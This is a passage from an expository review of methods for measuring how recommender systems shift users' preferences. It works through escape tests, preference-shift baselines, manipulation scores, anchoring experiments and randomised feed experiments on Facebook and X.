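The scores may also depend on how well the model imitates each person. Its predictions were less accurate for B than for A, and B had the lower score on every platform. For B, its average error was 19.1 seconds, about the same as for a language model without this training, though the trained model did better when errors were measured relative to viewing time. If the model often misjudges which videos B would enjoy, reversing its predictions gives the platform an unclear signal, and a weak response to that signal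 would look like resistance. Zhao and colleagues attribute Douyin's low score to B's mix of very short and very long views. Two people are too few to rule out either explanation.

Other audits with simulated users have included the missing comparison. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) measured how much recommendations differed between pairs of automated accounts that behaved identically. It also tried to reproduce audits from a few years earlier and found that many of their results no longer held. Changing only the evaluation metric could produce completely different findings. TikTok may also have failed to register some of the accounts' likes and follows, so an audit can mistake an action that never reached the recommender for one the recommender ignored.

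Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, ran an escape test using the viewing histories of 44 real people who watched a lot of far-right content. One account watched 30 videos from such a history and then 90 from the history of someone with moderate tastes, while a control account continued with the far-right history.

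The recommendations beside the video became indistinguishable from those of a moderate viewer within about 30 videos, but hardly changed for the control account. The homepage changed more slowly and still contained a few far-right videos after 90 videos. The homepage took longer to adjust when the account had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30. Users can estimate from this kind of result how much viewing it would take to get away from a topic, but they can't do so from either version of Bubble Escape Potential.

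In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared accounts that repeated a person's actual choices with accounts that had the same history but then only followed recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the gap was largest for people with the most partisan histories. They conclude that consumption on YouTube mostly reflects individual preferences. But those people had already been using YouTube, so its recommendations may have helped form those preferences.

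### Users who don't want to escape

Escape tests also cannot detect whether a recommender has changed what anyone likes. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, the written profile fixes each user's tastes, and the instructions determine whether the user explores. Zhao and colleagues reverse the behaviour of an account that has no tastes of its own. Both scores measure what a recommender would show to someone who behaved differently.

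The dog lover's app could pass every escape test and still have narrowed their interests. It would offer cooking videos to a user who tried one, but that makes no difference to someone who never does. To find out whether the app narrowed the dog lover's interests, a researcher has to estimate what they would have liked without it.

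## Preference shift measured against a baseline recommender

In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate this shift, which they want companies to use before releasing a new recommender. The method learns from past records how users' preferences tend to develop, simulates how they would develop under the new recommender, and compares the result with a baseline, such as the preferences the same users would have after seeing random slates.

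### From past choices to future preferences

Carroll and colleagues infer a user's preferences u from her choices, using a choice model in which an item x has the value u · x to her. In their experiments the model is the conditional logit, a standard formula in economics:

P(x | s, u) ∝ (share of x in slate s) × e^(β u · x)

The number β describes how consistently people choose what they value most. If half of a slate is football, which a viewer values at 1, and half is baking, which she values at 0, she picks football 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% when β is 4.

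A neural network then learns to estimate a user's preferences. It takes the slates she has seen and her choices so far, and outputs a probability distribution over her preferences at the next step. The choice model uses that distribution and the next slate to predict her next choice. Training adjusts the network so that these predictions fit users' actual choices, which means nobody has to label their preferences.

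To forecast what a new recommender would do to a user, the computer repeats four steps:

1. The network estimates her preferences from the record so far.
2. The new recommender produces a slate.
3. The choice model gives the probability of each choice, and the computer draws one.
4. The computer adds the slate and the choice to the record, as if they had really happened.

The average over many such runs is the forecast.

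A forecast that starts today misses any effect the old recommender has already had on the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a version that starts from the user's initial preferences. One network infers these from her later choices, and another simulates how they would have developed under a different recommender. This version addresses the question about the dog lover, but in tests it was generally somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

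### Two baselines and a distance

Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they consider unlikely to cause much trouble, and flag recommenders whose effects are far from these. This lets them avoid defining a harmful shift. Because no list of safe shifts is complete, they accept that the method will also flag some harmless recommenders.

The simplest approach is to count only unchanged preferences as safe, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal "very crude" because people's tastes change all the time without anything going wrong.

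Carroll and colleagues' other baseline is meant to capture how people's preferences would change naturally. Ideally, it would be the preferences of a user who could view and absorb the whole catalogue rather than a small, biased slate. Nobody can collect data on such users, so the researchers use the preferences that a user would develop under a recommender that picks slates at random.

The distance from either baseline is

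D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the user chose under the recommender being tested, uₜ is her preferences under that recommender, uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is her preferences under the baseline, and E is the average over possible runs. Suppose the baking viewer now values a baking video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.3 after a month of random slates. Each baking video she watches then adds 0.6 to the distance.

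An operator can also use the baselines in training. The penalised recommender in the experiments maximises the sum of each chosen item's values under current preferences, initial preferences, and the preferences that random slates would have produced. This is equivalent to maximising engagement minus a third of each distance.

### The incentive from long-horizon training

Training a recommender to maximise only the next click does not reward it for changing users' preferences, because any benefit would come later. Long-horizon training, usually with reinforcement learning, rewards total clicks over many steps, so it can reward such changes.

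Suppose a viewer would click on 60% of football videos and 50% of baking videos this evening, but three evenings of baking videos would make her like baking enough to click on 90% of them. Over ten evenings with one video each, showing only football would bring 6 clicks on average, while showing only baking would bring 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.8. A recommender that considers only the current evening's click would show football every evening, but training on the ten-evening total favours shifting her preference towards baking, even if nobody at the company intends it.

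The polarising strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation also sacrificed clicks early and gained them later. Carroll and colleagues also cite Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) on these incentives and for the proposal to avoid them by keeping recommenders short-sighted. They add that short-sighted recommenders can still influence people in undesirable ways, since a system can change its users without an incentive to do so.

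Another proposal still has the recommender optimize over a long horizon, but for different preferences. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that the incentive to manipulate preferences disappears if the recommender serves the preferences a user would have had without ever interacting with it. The operator would need to estimate those preferences, which again requires choosing a baseline.

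### A simulation that rewards manipulation

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users so that they could compare its estimates with the users' true preferences. In the simulation, each taste and each item is a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The catalogue covers the circle evenly, and the users' initial tastes lie around 130°.

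The rule for how the simulated users' tastes change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. The users expect future slates to contain even more of whatever is most common in the current one. If a slate is 60% football and 40% baking, they expect 77% football from then on. They tend to adopt tastes that the expected slates would satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues built this environment so that manipulation would increase engagement. Users choose most consistently when their tastes are near 270°, where β is 4, with a smaller peak near 80°, where β is 1. Consistent users engage more, so a recommender benefits from shifting people's tastes to 270°, even though this is 140° away from where they started. The team acknowledges that they chose the set-up to make a long-horizon recommender act on this incentive, and that real settings may not have this property.

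They generated 10,000 records of ten steps each and used 7,500 to train the network and 2,500 to check it. But in the first comparison of recommenders, they used the simulated users' true rules instead of the network's estimates. The table gives totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs. The short-sighted and long-horizon systems used the same software and differed only in how much weight they gave future rewards.

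| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-slate preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, 31% above the short-sighted one. But the items its users chose would have had no value to them under their initial preferences, and negative value under the preferences they would have developed from random slates. Its distance was 7.57 from initial preferences and 8.58 from random-slate preferences, while both distances were about 3.7 for the short-sighted recommender. The short-sighted recommender pushed users towards the same part of the circle but less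 strongly, so removing the long-horizon incentive roughly halved the measured shift.

The random-slate distance is larger for the long-horizon system because random slates moved tastes in the opposite direction, towards 80°. An item at 270° has a value of 1 for a user whose taste is also at 270°, −0.77 for a user still at 130°, and −0.98 for a user at 80°.

The penalised long-horizon recommender has by far the highest sum, but this is weak evidence for the measure because the team trained it to maximise that sum. The two unpenalised systems provide better evidence. The long-horizon one has the lower sum, and its effects also looked more worrying to the team, although this was their own judgement of a plot of directions on a circle.

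Avoiding the shift also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30% that left the penalised system below the ordinary short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it would probably matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

### When the network has to estimate the shift

A real operator doesn't know how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the evaluation using the network's estimates. The table compares the resulting distances for the two long-horizon recommenders.

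| Recommender and baseline | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, from initial preferences | 7.57 | 4.30 |
| Unpenalised, from random-slate preferences | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Penalised, from initial preferences | −0.93 | −0.15 |
| Penalised, from random-slate preferences | 0.71 | 1.54 |

The estimates still rank the penalised recommender as safer, the result Carroll and colleagues emphasise. But they understate the unpenalised system's distance from random-slate preferences by more than half. An operator with a fixed limit of 5, for example, would have approved a recommender whose true distance was 8.58. The estimates also put two penalised systems in the wrong order, one trained on the true user rules and the other on the network's simulated users.

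The network probably underestimated the shift because it had to predict how people respond to long series of one-sided slates, which were rare in its training data. The data was otherwise well suited to the task. According to the paper, the past recommenders picked slates without regard to what the user had done, and about 40% of the slates had the same mix as the whole catalogue. An ordinary service's records contain mostly slates that its software predicted each user would like, so they offer little evidence of how a football fan would change after a month of random videos.

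Carroll and colleagues hope that services have used enough different recommenders over the years to fill such gaps. Deliberate variation, such as Netflix's partly random recommendations, would be more reliable.

Another problem with real records is that researchers can check a network's predictions of choices against what people chose, but not its estimates of preferences. Suppose a viewer picks football over baking 73% of the time, and a year later 95% of the time. If β is 1 throughout, the gap between how much she values the two has tripled, from 1 to 3. But the gap may have stayed at 1 while β rose from 1 to 3, perhaps because her brother stopped using her account. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether her taste changed.

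The estimates therefore depend heavily on the choice model. Carroll and colleagues argue that estimating preferences and how they change would be too difficult without assuming one, and that earlier work assumed more, namely the full rules by which preferences change. When they gave the network a choice model with the wrong values of β, its estimates were still almost as good as those of a method given the users' rules, but they got worse as the choice model became less accurate. A poor choice model also tends to predict choices less well, which gives researchers some warning, though not in a case like the shared account.

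### Shifts that don't affect the distance

Even with perfect estimates of preferences, the formula leaves out some changes. Suppose a viewer's taste for cooking and political leaning are (0.9, 0.4) under the baseline and (0.9, −0.4) under the recommender, where the sign of the second number shows which political side she favors. If she chooses a cooking video with no political content, (1, 0), its value is 0.9 in both cases, so the formula gives a distance of zero. The straight-line distance between the two preference vectors is 0.8.

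The distance depends only on the items people choose, so it responds more to tastes they gain than to tastes they lose. If a recommender made someone lose interest in history documentaries, he would stop choosing them, and they would stop contributing to the total. If he still watched one occasionally, its value would be lower under his current preferences than under the baseline, and the distance would fall. Barrier-to-Exit has the opposite limitation because it applies only to tastes that fade.

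Positive and negative differences can also cancel out. If one chosen item is worth 0.5 more than under the baseline and the next is worth 0.5 less, the distance is zero, although both tastes have changed. The total can also be negative, as it was for the penalised long-horizon recommender, whose users chose items that suited their initial tastes better than their current ones. Under this formula, showing people items they have grown out of scores better than leaving their tastes unchanged.

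Carroll and colleagues note that other distances could easily replace theirs. Comparing whole preference vectors would solve these problems, but it would require good estimates of tastes that a user's choices reveal little about. Another option is to simulate the choices the user would make from one fixed slate under each set of preferences, then calculate the total variation distance between the two choice distributions. The slate would have to include political videos to reveal the change in the cooking fan's preferences.

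### What counts as natural

A random slate reflects the catalogue, so the natural baseline depends on what the company stocks. Suppose 80% of a site's videos are about football and 20% about baking. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users would soon expect 98% football, and their tastes would drift towards it. A recommender that turned everyone into a football fan would then be close to the baseline. If the site added baking videos until the catalogue was evenly split, the same recommender showing the same slates would be further from the baseline.

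Operators influence which content gets made as well as which content gets recommended. If a platform pays its creators by the view and outrage attracts views, creators will produce more outrage content, and random slates will contain more of it. A user who develops a taste for outrage on that platform would then be counted as having changed naturally under this baseline.

Random slates are also a poor substitute for having no recommender. Without one, people would search, browse by genre or ask their friends. In the simulation, users must pick something from every slate, but real people offered random videos might leave.

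*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* calls the general approach promising. However, it criticises the random-slate definition for being pragmatic and for leaving out meta-preferences, such as whether a user welcomes the change.

Initial preferences don't depend on the catalogue in this way, but using them as a baseline requires choosing when to start. The first record of a user may have been made after she had already used the service for years, or when she was fourteen. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained only to stay close to initial preferences would act to keep people's tastes from changing. They hedge by adding the two baseline terms together, but this doesn't settle which baseline is right when they disagree.

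### Understanding users or exploiting them

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, examine the problem from the operator's perspective. When a new algorithm gets more clicks, it may model users' preferences better or exploit limits of their rationality, such as the decoy effect, in which an option looks more attractive beside a similar but worse one. The team built a benchmark called Mirror to distinguish between these two explanations.

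The benchmark first shows every item to each simulated user on its own. The probability of a click is the user's initial preference for that item, and the highest-scoring items are the user's favourites. The recommender then trains on past interactions and selects or ranks items for the same users. Two quantities describe the result:

C = average probability that a user clicks on a recommended item

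F = share of clicks that go to favourites

If the click probabilities for three items are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and only the second is a favourite, C is 0.6 and F is 0.5. The Manipulation Score compares these with C₀ and F₀, the values for the same items in an unbiased order, which follows the user's initial preferences:

Manipulation Score = exp(max{(F₀ − F) / (F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀) / (C + C₀), 0})

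The score is 1 if, compared with the unbiased order, users click no more often and at least as large a share of their clicks goes to favourites. It rises when users click more often or when a smaller share of their clicks goes to favourites. The maximum is e², about 7.4.

The results here come from the first version of *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022). The abstract of the 2024 journal version has the same main conclusions.

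One experiment tested three algorithms on 35,000 queries from a dataset of web searches, using a model trained on real clicks to simulate the users. DeepFM scores each item separately. LambdaFM has the same structure but is trained on comparisons between pairs of items. SetRank takes the whole slate as input, so it can learn how items affect each other. Half of the training data came from slates in the unbiased order, and half from slates in whichever order produced the most clicks.

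| Ranking | C | F | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased order | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Order with the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

SetRank got the most clicks of the three algorithms, and a smaller share of its clicks went to favourites than with DeepFM. Multiplying C by F suggests that the share fell partly because users clicked on fewer favourites, and not only because they clicked on extra items. Per 1,000 items shown, the unbiased order produced roughly 164 clicks on favourites, SetRank 148, and the order with the most clicks 128.

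These figures support Zhu and colleagues' central claim that a higher click rate doesn't prove that an algorithm understands users better. They are weaker evidence for ranking the algorithms, because SetRank's click rate is only 0.2 percentage points above DeepFM's, and SetRank's gain over the unbiased order is about a fifth of the largest possible gain.

The training data had a larger effect. As the share of slates designed for clicks increased, all three algorithms tended to get more clicks, with a smaller share of them on favourites. A company could therefore pass on manipulation from an old recommender to a new one just by training the new one on the old one's records.

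### Problems with the Manipulation Score

Zhu and colleagues want to measure only "effective" manipulation, which both draws users away from their favourites and increases clicks. But the formula adds the two effects, so either one is enough to raise the score. LambdaFM got fewer clicks than SetRank, and a smaller share of them were on users' favourites. The team gives this as an example of ignoring preferences without much benefit to the platform, yet LambdaFM scores higher than SetRank.

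The team's example of the decoy effect shows how much this matters. A user chooses between three ways to travel. The favourite is fast and expensive, an alternative is slow and cheap, and the decoy is slower and more expensive than the alternative. The user always looks at the first item in the list, but looks at the second only 80% of the time and the third only 60%. In another list, a compromise between the favourite and the alternative replaces the decoy.

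| List | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| With decoy, favourite first | 25.6% | 49.9% |
| With decoy, favourite last | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| Without decoy, favourite first | 26.6% | 45.1% |
| Without decoy, favourite last | 26.6% | 21.4% |

Moving the favourite to the bottom halves its share of clicks whether or not there is a decoy. The decoy raises total clicks only slightly. Compared with the lists that put the favourite first, the Manipulation Score is 1.44 with the decoy and 1.43 without it. The list without the decoy does not benefit the platform, but its score is almost the same because the score mainly reflects the favourite's position.

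The definition of an unbiased order, read literally, causes another error because it accepts any list whose items appear in order of their click probabilities within that list. The manipulative list meets this condition, with probabilities of 39%, 21% and 19%, so it would count as unbiased and score 1. The team evidently meant the order of initial preferences, since it uses that order in the experiments.

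In another test, Zhu and colleagues trained the algorithms only on slates designed for clicks. DeepFM placed the user's favourite at an average position of 2.56 out of five and the least favourite at 3.47. SetRank placed both at 3.00. They conclude that SetRank manipulates more, but a random order would also give an average position of 3. The result is as consistent with a ranking unrelated to initial preferences as with one that works against them.

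None of these tests shows a change in taste. A traveller who picks the slow train because of a decoy may want the fast one again the next day. In the revised version, Zhu and colleagues assume that behaviour reflects a user's preferences at that moment, so they treat even this brief effect as a change in preference. They count any such change as manipulation if it increases the platform's revenue, for instance through more clicks.

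In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues object to equating manipulation with "any significant change in preference". Zhu and colleagues' definition is narrower because of its revenue condition, but it would still count the baking viewer's case as manipulation if she loved her new hobby and watched more videos because of it.

### Preference Shift over repeated rounds

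For recommendations over several rounds, Zhu and colleagues add a measure called Preference Shift. It compares a user's ranked list of favourites at the start, L₀, with the list after r rounds, Lᵣ:

PSᵣ = 1 − (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (overlap of the top d items in L₀ and Lᵣ) / d

The sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The score is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, determines how much the top of the list matters. If a user's two favourite items swap places and nothing else changes, the score is 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.1 when p is 0.9. Scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same p. Because the measure uses only the order of favourites, it also misses tastes that grow stronger without changing rank.

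The first experiment applied this measure to simulated users, who had tastes for ten topics and a limited amount of time. High-quality items took less of their time, so a recommender could get more clicks in the long run by shifting their tastes towards topics with better items.

| Recommender | C | F | Preference Shift after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows initial tastes | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.002 |
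| DNN (no click history) | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.007 |
| GRU (uses recent clicks) | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.014 |
| Plans ahead for total clicks | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.020 |

In the first nine rounds, the recommender that planned ahead got fewer clicks than the one that followed users' initial tastes, but from the tenth round it got more. Long-horizon training creates an incentive to make this trade-off, although here the team wrote the planning rule by hand. The GRU wasn't designed to plan, but half of its training data came from the planner, and it behaved much like the planner. Penalising long-horizon training may therefore not be enough if a short-sighted system can learn the same behaviour from old records.

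The planner also may not have harmed anyone. It moved people towards topics with better items, and a user might be grateful for that.

The last experiment used a model of users trained on records from NetEase, a games company. Zhu and colleagues compared two algorithms, GRU and DIN, with and without information about recent clicks. When all the training data came from a reinforcement-learning recommender that maximised clicks, the versions with recent clicks got more clicks, had a smaller share of clicks on favourites, and produced slightly higher Preference Shift. When most of the data came from a recommender that followed initial preferences, the versions without recent clicks shifted users' preferences more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated, but they experimented only on models trained on real users' behaviour.

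The choice of baseline also matters a great deal in this experiment. The reinforcement-learning recommender had a Preference Shift of 0.77, far above the artificial planner's 0.02. But the recommender that followed initial preferences, and got practically all of its clicks on initial favourites, had a Preference Shift of 0.65. The reinforcement-learning system appears to have replaced most of users' tastes when measured from where they started, but its shift was 0.12 larger than the other recommender's.

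## Experiments that measure tastes and attitudes directly

Carroll et al. and Zhu et al. inferred preferences from choices and experimented on simulated users. A more direct method is to randomly assign real people to different recommendations, then ask them what they like or believe. The field experiments at Spotify and the North American retailer also randomly assigned people, but recorded only what they consumed.

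Suppose a video site shows extra baking videos to 1,000 randomly chosen viewers for a month and leaves another 1,000 with their usual recommendations. It then asks everyone to rate their interest in baking from 1 to 7. The first group averages 4.3 and the second 4.0, so the estimated effect is 0.3 points. Cold weather or a popular baking show may also have changed people's interest, but these affect both groups about equally, so they contribute little to the difference.

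The 0.3-point difference is still relative to the usual recommendations, which may already have raised everyone's interest. Individual changes can also cancel out in the averages, as in Lanzetti and colleagues' model. Asking everyone before the month as well as after it would let the researcher check whether individual answers moved further in the treated group.

### Predicted ratings that pull ratings towards them

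Many sites display a prediction of how much the user will like an item. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments that tested whether this prediction acts as an anchor, meaning that people's own judgements move towards it.

In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Most read that a recommender system predicted they would give it either 4.5 or 1.5 stars. The researchers had made up both predictions. Some people saw the prediction before the episode and others afterwards, just before rating it. Another version described the system as in early development and its prediction as tentative. The table gives the average ratings. People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars.

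| Displayed prediction | Before watching | After watching | Before watching, tentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The middle column is the most informative because these participants saw the number after they had finished the episode, so it can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching. It still moved their ratings about as much as it moved the other participants' ratings. The team concluded that the number influences people's ratings while they are working out their answer.

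The 0.25-star difference was not statistically significant, and the team also concluded from this that people respond less to a system that seems unreliable. But the gap between the 0.70-star and 0.25-star effects is only about 1.3 times its standard error, calculated from the group averages and standard deviations, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that perceived reliability matters.

Another experiment used a working recommender instead of invented numbers. The recommender picked a show that each participant hadn't seen. It showed some of the 197 participants its real prediction, and others a prediction 1.5 stars too high or too low. People who saw the inflated prediction rated the show 0.40 stars above the real one on average, and those who saw the deflated prediction rated it 0.12 stars below. A three-star difference in the displayed prediction therefore changed ratings by about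 half a star. Ratings were practically the same whether people saw the real prediction or none.

In the last experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown beside predicted ratings that the researchers had altered by up to 1.5 stars. Each star added or subtracted moved the average rating by 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect varied greatly between people, and some were hardly influenced at all.

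### A higher rating without a stronger taste

The result for jokes can be written as

r = u + 0.35e

where u is the rating someone would have given without an altered prediction, r is the rating they gave, and e is the error that the researchers added to the prediction. Random assignment shows that e affects r. It can't show whether the number changed the person's enjoyment or only the number of stars they reported, because the ratings would be the same in both cases.

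The difference matters for a recommender that learns from ratings. Suppose a shop adds one star to every prediction to sell more, and bases its next predictions entirely on the latest ratings. If each added star raises ratings by 0.35 stars, the first ratings are 0.35 stars too high. The next predictions are then 1.35 stars too high, so the ratings that follow are 0.35 × 1.35 = 0.47 stars too high. If the effect stays constant, the error in the ratings approaches 0.35 / (1 − 0.35) = 0.54 stars. Once the shop stops inflating its predictions, the error shrinks by about two thirds each round.

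To a researcher with only the ratings, customers would seem to grow fonder of what the shop sells and later lose interest, even though their tastes had stayed the same. Barrier-to-Exit would have the same error because it adds up ratings. The experiments don't show whether the pull stays constant, since each participant attended only one session. The team left open how far repeated biased recommendations could move people.

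Correcting the ratings afterwards is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls algorithmic correction "very problematic", most likely because anchoring affects different users and items differently. It recommends that sites prevent the bias when they collect ratings. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), a follow-up by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that the size of the bias depends on how a site displays its predictions. One reason is that a prediction shown in stars uses the same scale as the user's own rating.

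A researcher could test whether tastes have changed by asking participants to rate the episode again some weeks later without showing them a prediction, or by letting them choose between another episode and a different show. If those who had seen a prediction of 4.5 stars still gave higher ratings, or chose another episode more often, the prediction probably affected more than how they filled in the original form. Even then, some participants might only be remembering their earlier answer.

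### Songs with a warning or a promise

A music experiment avoided the problem of a shared scale by giving its cues in words. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, analysed data from 28 people who had rated 64 songs about three months earlier. Each person heard ten-second excerpts from the 15 songs they had rated highest and the 15 they had rated lowest. Before each excerpt, they received a message that they would like or dislike the song, and afterwards they rated the excerpt from 1 to 9.

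The messages came from three simulated recommenders, which were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Nobody told the participants these figures, but they rated how much they trusted the system every ten songs. Trust was higher for the more accurate recommenders from the first ten songs onwards.

A "dislike" message lowered people's ratings of songs they had liked by 0.78 points, and a "like" message raised their ratings of songs they had disliked by 0.55 points. This is more convincing than a comparison of unfamiliar songs would be, because the earlier ratings showed roughly what each person thought of each song before receiving any recommender's message about it.

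Cheung and colleagues also report that trust strengthens the effect, but the evidence is weaker. In their main analysis, the messages had about the same influence whatever the system's accuracy. A difference appeared only when they compared each song's rating with the rating of the same song under the 50% system. In that comparison, "dislike" messages lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more under the most accurate system than under the least accurate one, but "like" messages showed no such difference.

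The least accurate system's "like" messages usually came before songs that the listener disliked. According to a learning model that Cheung and colleagues fitted to the ratings, participants came to expect less enjoyment after a "like" message than after a "dislike" one. If the messages worked only by changing what people expected to enjoy, their influence should have reversed under this system, but the main analysis showed no sign of a reversal. Some participants may have adjusted their ratings to fit the wording, even after learning that it was usually wrong.

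Recommendations can also change what people expect from things they haven't tried. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes an earlier field experiment in which Aridor and colleagues asked MovieLens members how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Recommendations shifted these expectations and, through them, what members watched. This is another way for consumption to change while taste stays the same. A viewer may start watching baking films because a site has convinced her they are good, without becoming fonder of baking.

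### A more varied feed on Facebook

The largest experiments with direct questions are about politics. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) examined data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in 2020. Most of what these users saw came from like-minded sources (friends, pages and groups with politics similar to their own), but only a small fraction of it was political information or news.

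The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. For the treatment group, Facebook reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 presidential election. These users saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The researchers surveyed both groups and found no measurable difference on any of eight measures, including feelings towards the two parties, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023) presents the result as a test of the idea that echo chambers increase polarisation.

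The intervention would have clearly raised a diversity score. Suppose 54% of a user's feed comes from like-minded sources, 26% from neutral ones and 20% from opposing ones. If Facebook cuts the first share by a third and the others grow in proportion, the shares become 36%, 36% and 28%. Entropy over the three kinds of source rises from 1.00 to 1.09, almost the maximum of 1.10. Exposure can therefore become considerably more varied without any change in attitudes that the surveys can detect.

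The small amount of political content may explain much of this. If a feed of 100 posts includes seven about politics, five of them from like-minded sources, then cutting posts from those sources by a third removes fewer than two political posts. The other posts removed are about non-political subjects, such as holidays and football. The users had also formed their views over years before the experiment, and during it they also heard about the election from television, family and friends.

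The result shows that reducing like-minded content for some months didn't measurably change the politics of adults who already used Facebook. It doesn't rule out that such content affected some people.

### Hostile posts and the algorithmic feed on X

Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) changed the ranking of hostile political posts on X during the 2024 presidential campaign without the company's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

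After ten days, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had seen more felt colder by about the same amount. Because the effect appeared in both directions, it is hard to attribute to the extension itself or to taking part in a study.

The experiment targeted hostility, not variety. Suppose one post explains a party's position on a vote in Congress, while another from the same party about the same vote calls its opponents traitors. Replacing one with the other would not change a diversity score based on topics or political sides. Re-ranking may also have altered the mix of topics somewhat, but such a score would not measure the intended change in hostility.

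Gauthier and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) tested X's own recommender in a seven-week experiment in 2023. They randomly assigned almost 5,000 active users in the United States to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows.

Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on issues including policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional news organisations. Switching in either direction did not significantly change users' party affiliation or their feelings about the opposing party, so a study that measured only those would have found no significant effect.

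Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

This complicates any attempt to measure a recommender's influence by removing it. Suppose a recommender moved someone's opinion from 40 to 50 on some scale in the first year, and the accounts she followed that year keep it at 50. A researcher who turns the recommender off in the second year finds no change and may conclude that it had no influence, even though it caused the original shift. The Facebook experiment also altered the feeds of established users, so it may have missed earlier influence in the same way.

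Entropy doesn't depend on which side has the larger share, so a researcher who knew only how varied X's feed was could not have predicted the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found. The researcher would also have needed to know what the feed promoted.

### How well people report their own tastes

These experiments depend on people giving meaningful answers about themselves. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt such answers, some of which Chen and colleagues review. People misjudge how their liking for something will change with repeated exposure, and they overestimate how strongly they will react to future events.

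Chen and colleagues tested how well people predict their own film ratings. Between March 2023 and May 2024, MovieLens members were asked on the site's homepage whether they had seen a film and, if not, how they thought they would rate it. Members made 26,020 guesses, and in 551 cases they later rated the film, at least a day after the guess. The researchers compared these guesses with the site's predictions and with recommenders they had trained on up to 33 million ratings. The combined model in the table uses all the machine predictions and facts about the film and the member.

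| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 stars | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 stars | 66% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 stars | 64% |
| MovieLens prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 stars | 56% |

The members' guesses were closest to the later ratings, which were only 0.02 stars lower on average than the guesses. When Chen and colleagues added the guess to the combined model, its mean squared error fell by 26%, so people knew something about their tastes that the records of their behaviour did not contain. The advantage is less certain for ranking one member's films, because the gap between the member and the trained recommenders could be due to chance.

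Anchoring can't easily explain the result, because MovieLens's forecasts did worst of the four. The site shows its predictions throughout, so anchoring should have pulled the later ratings towards them and made the forecasts look better than they were.

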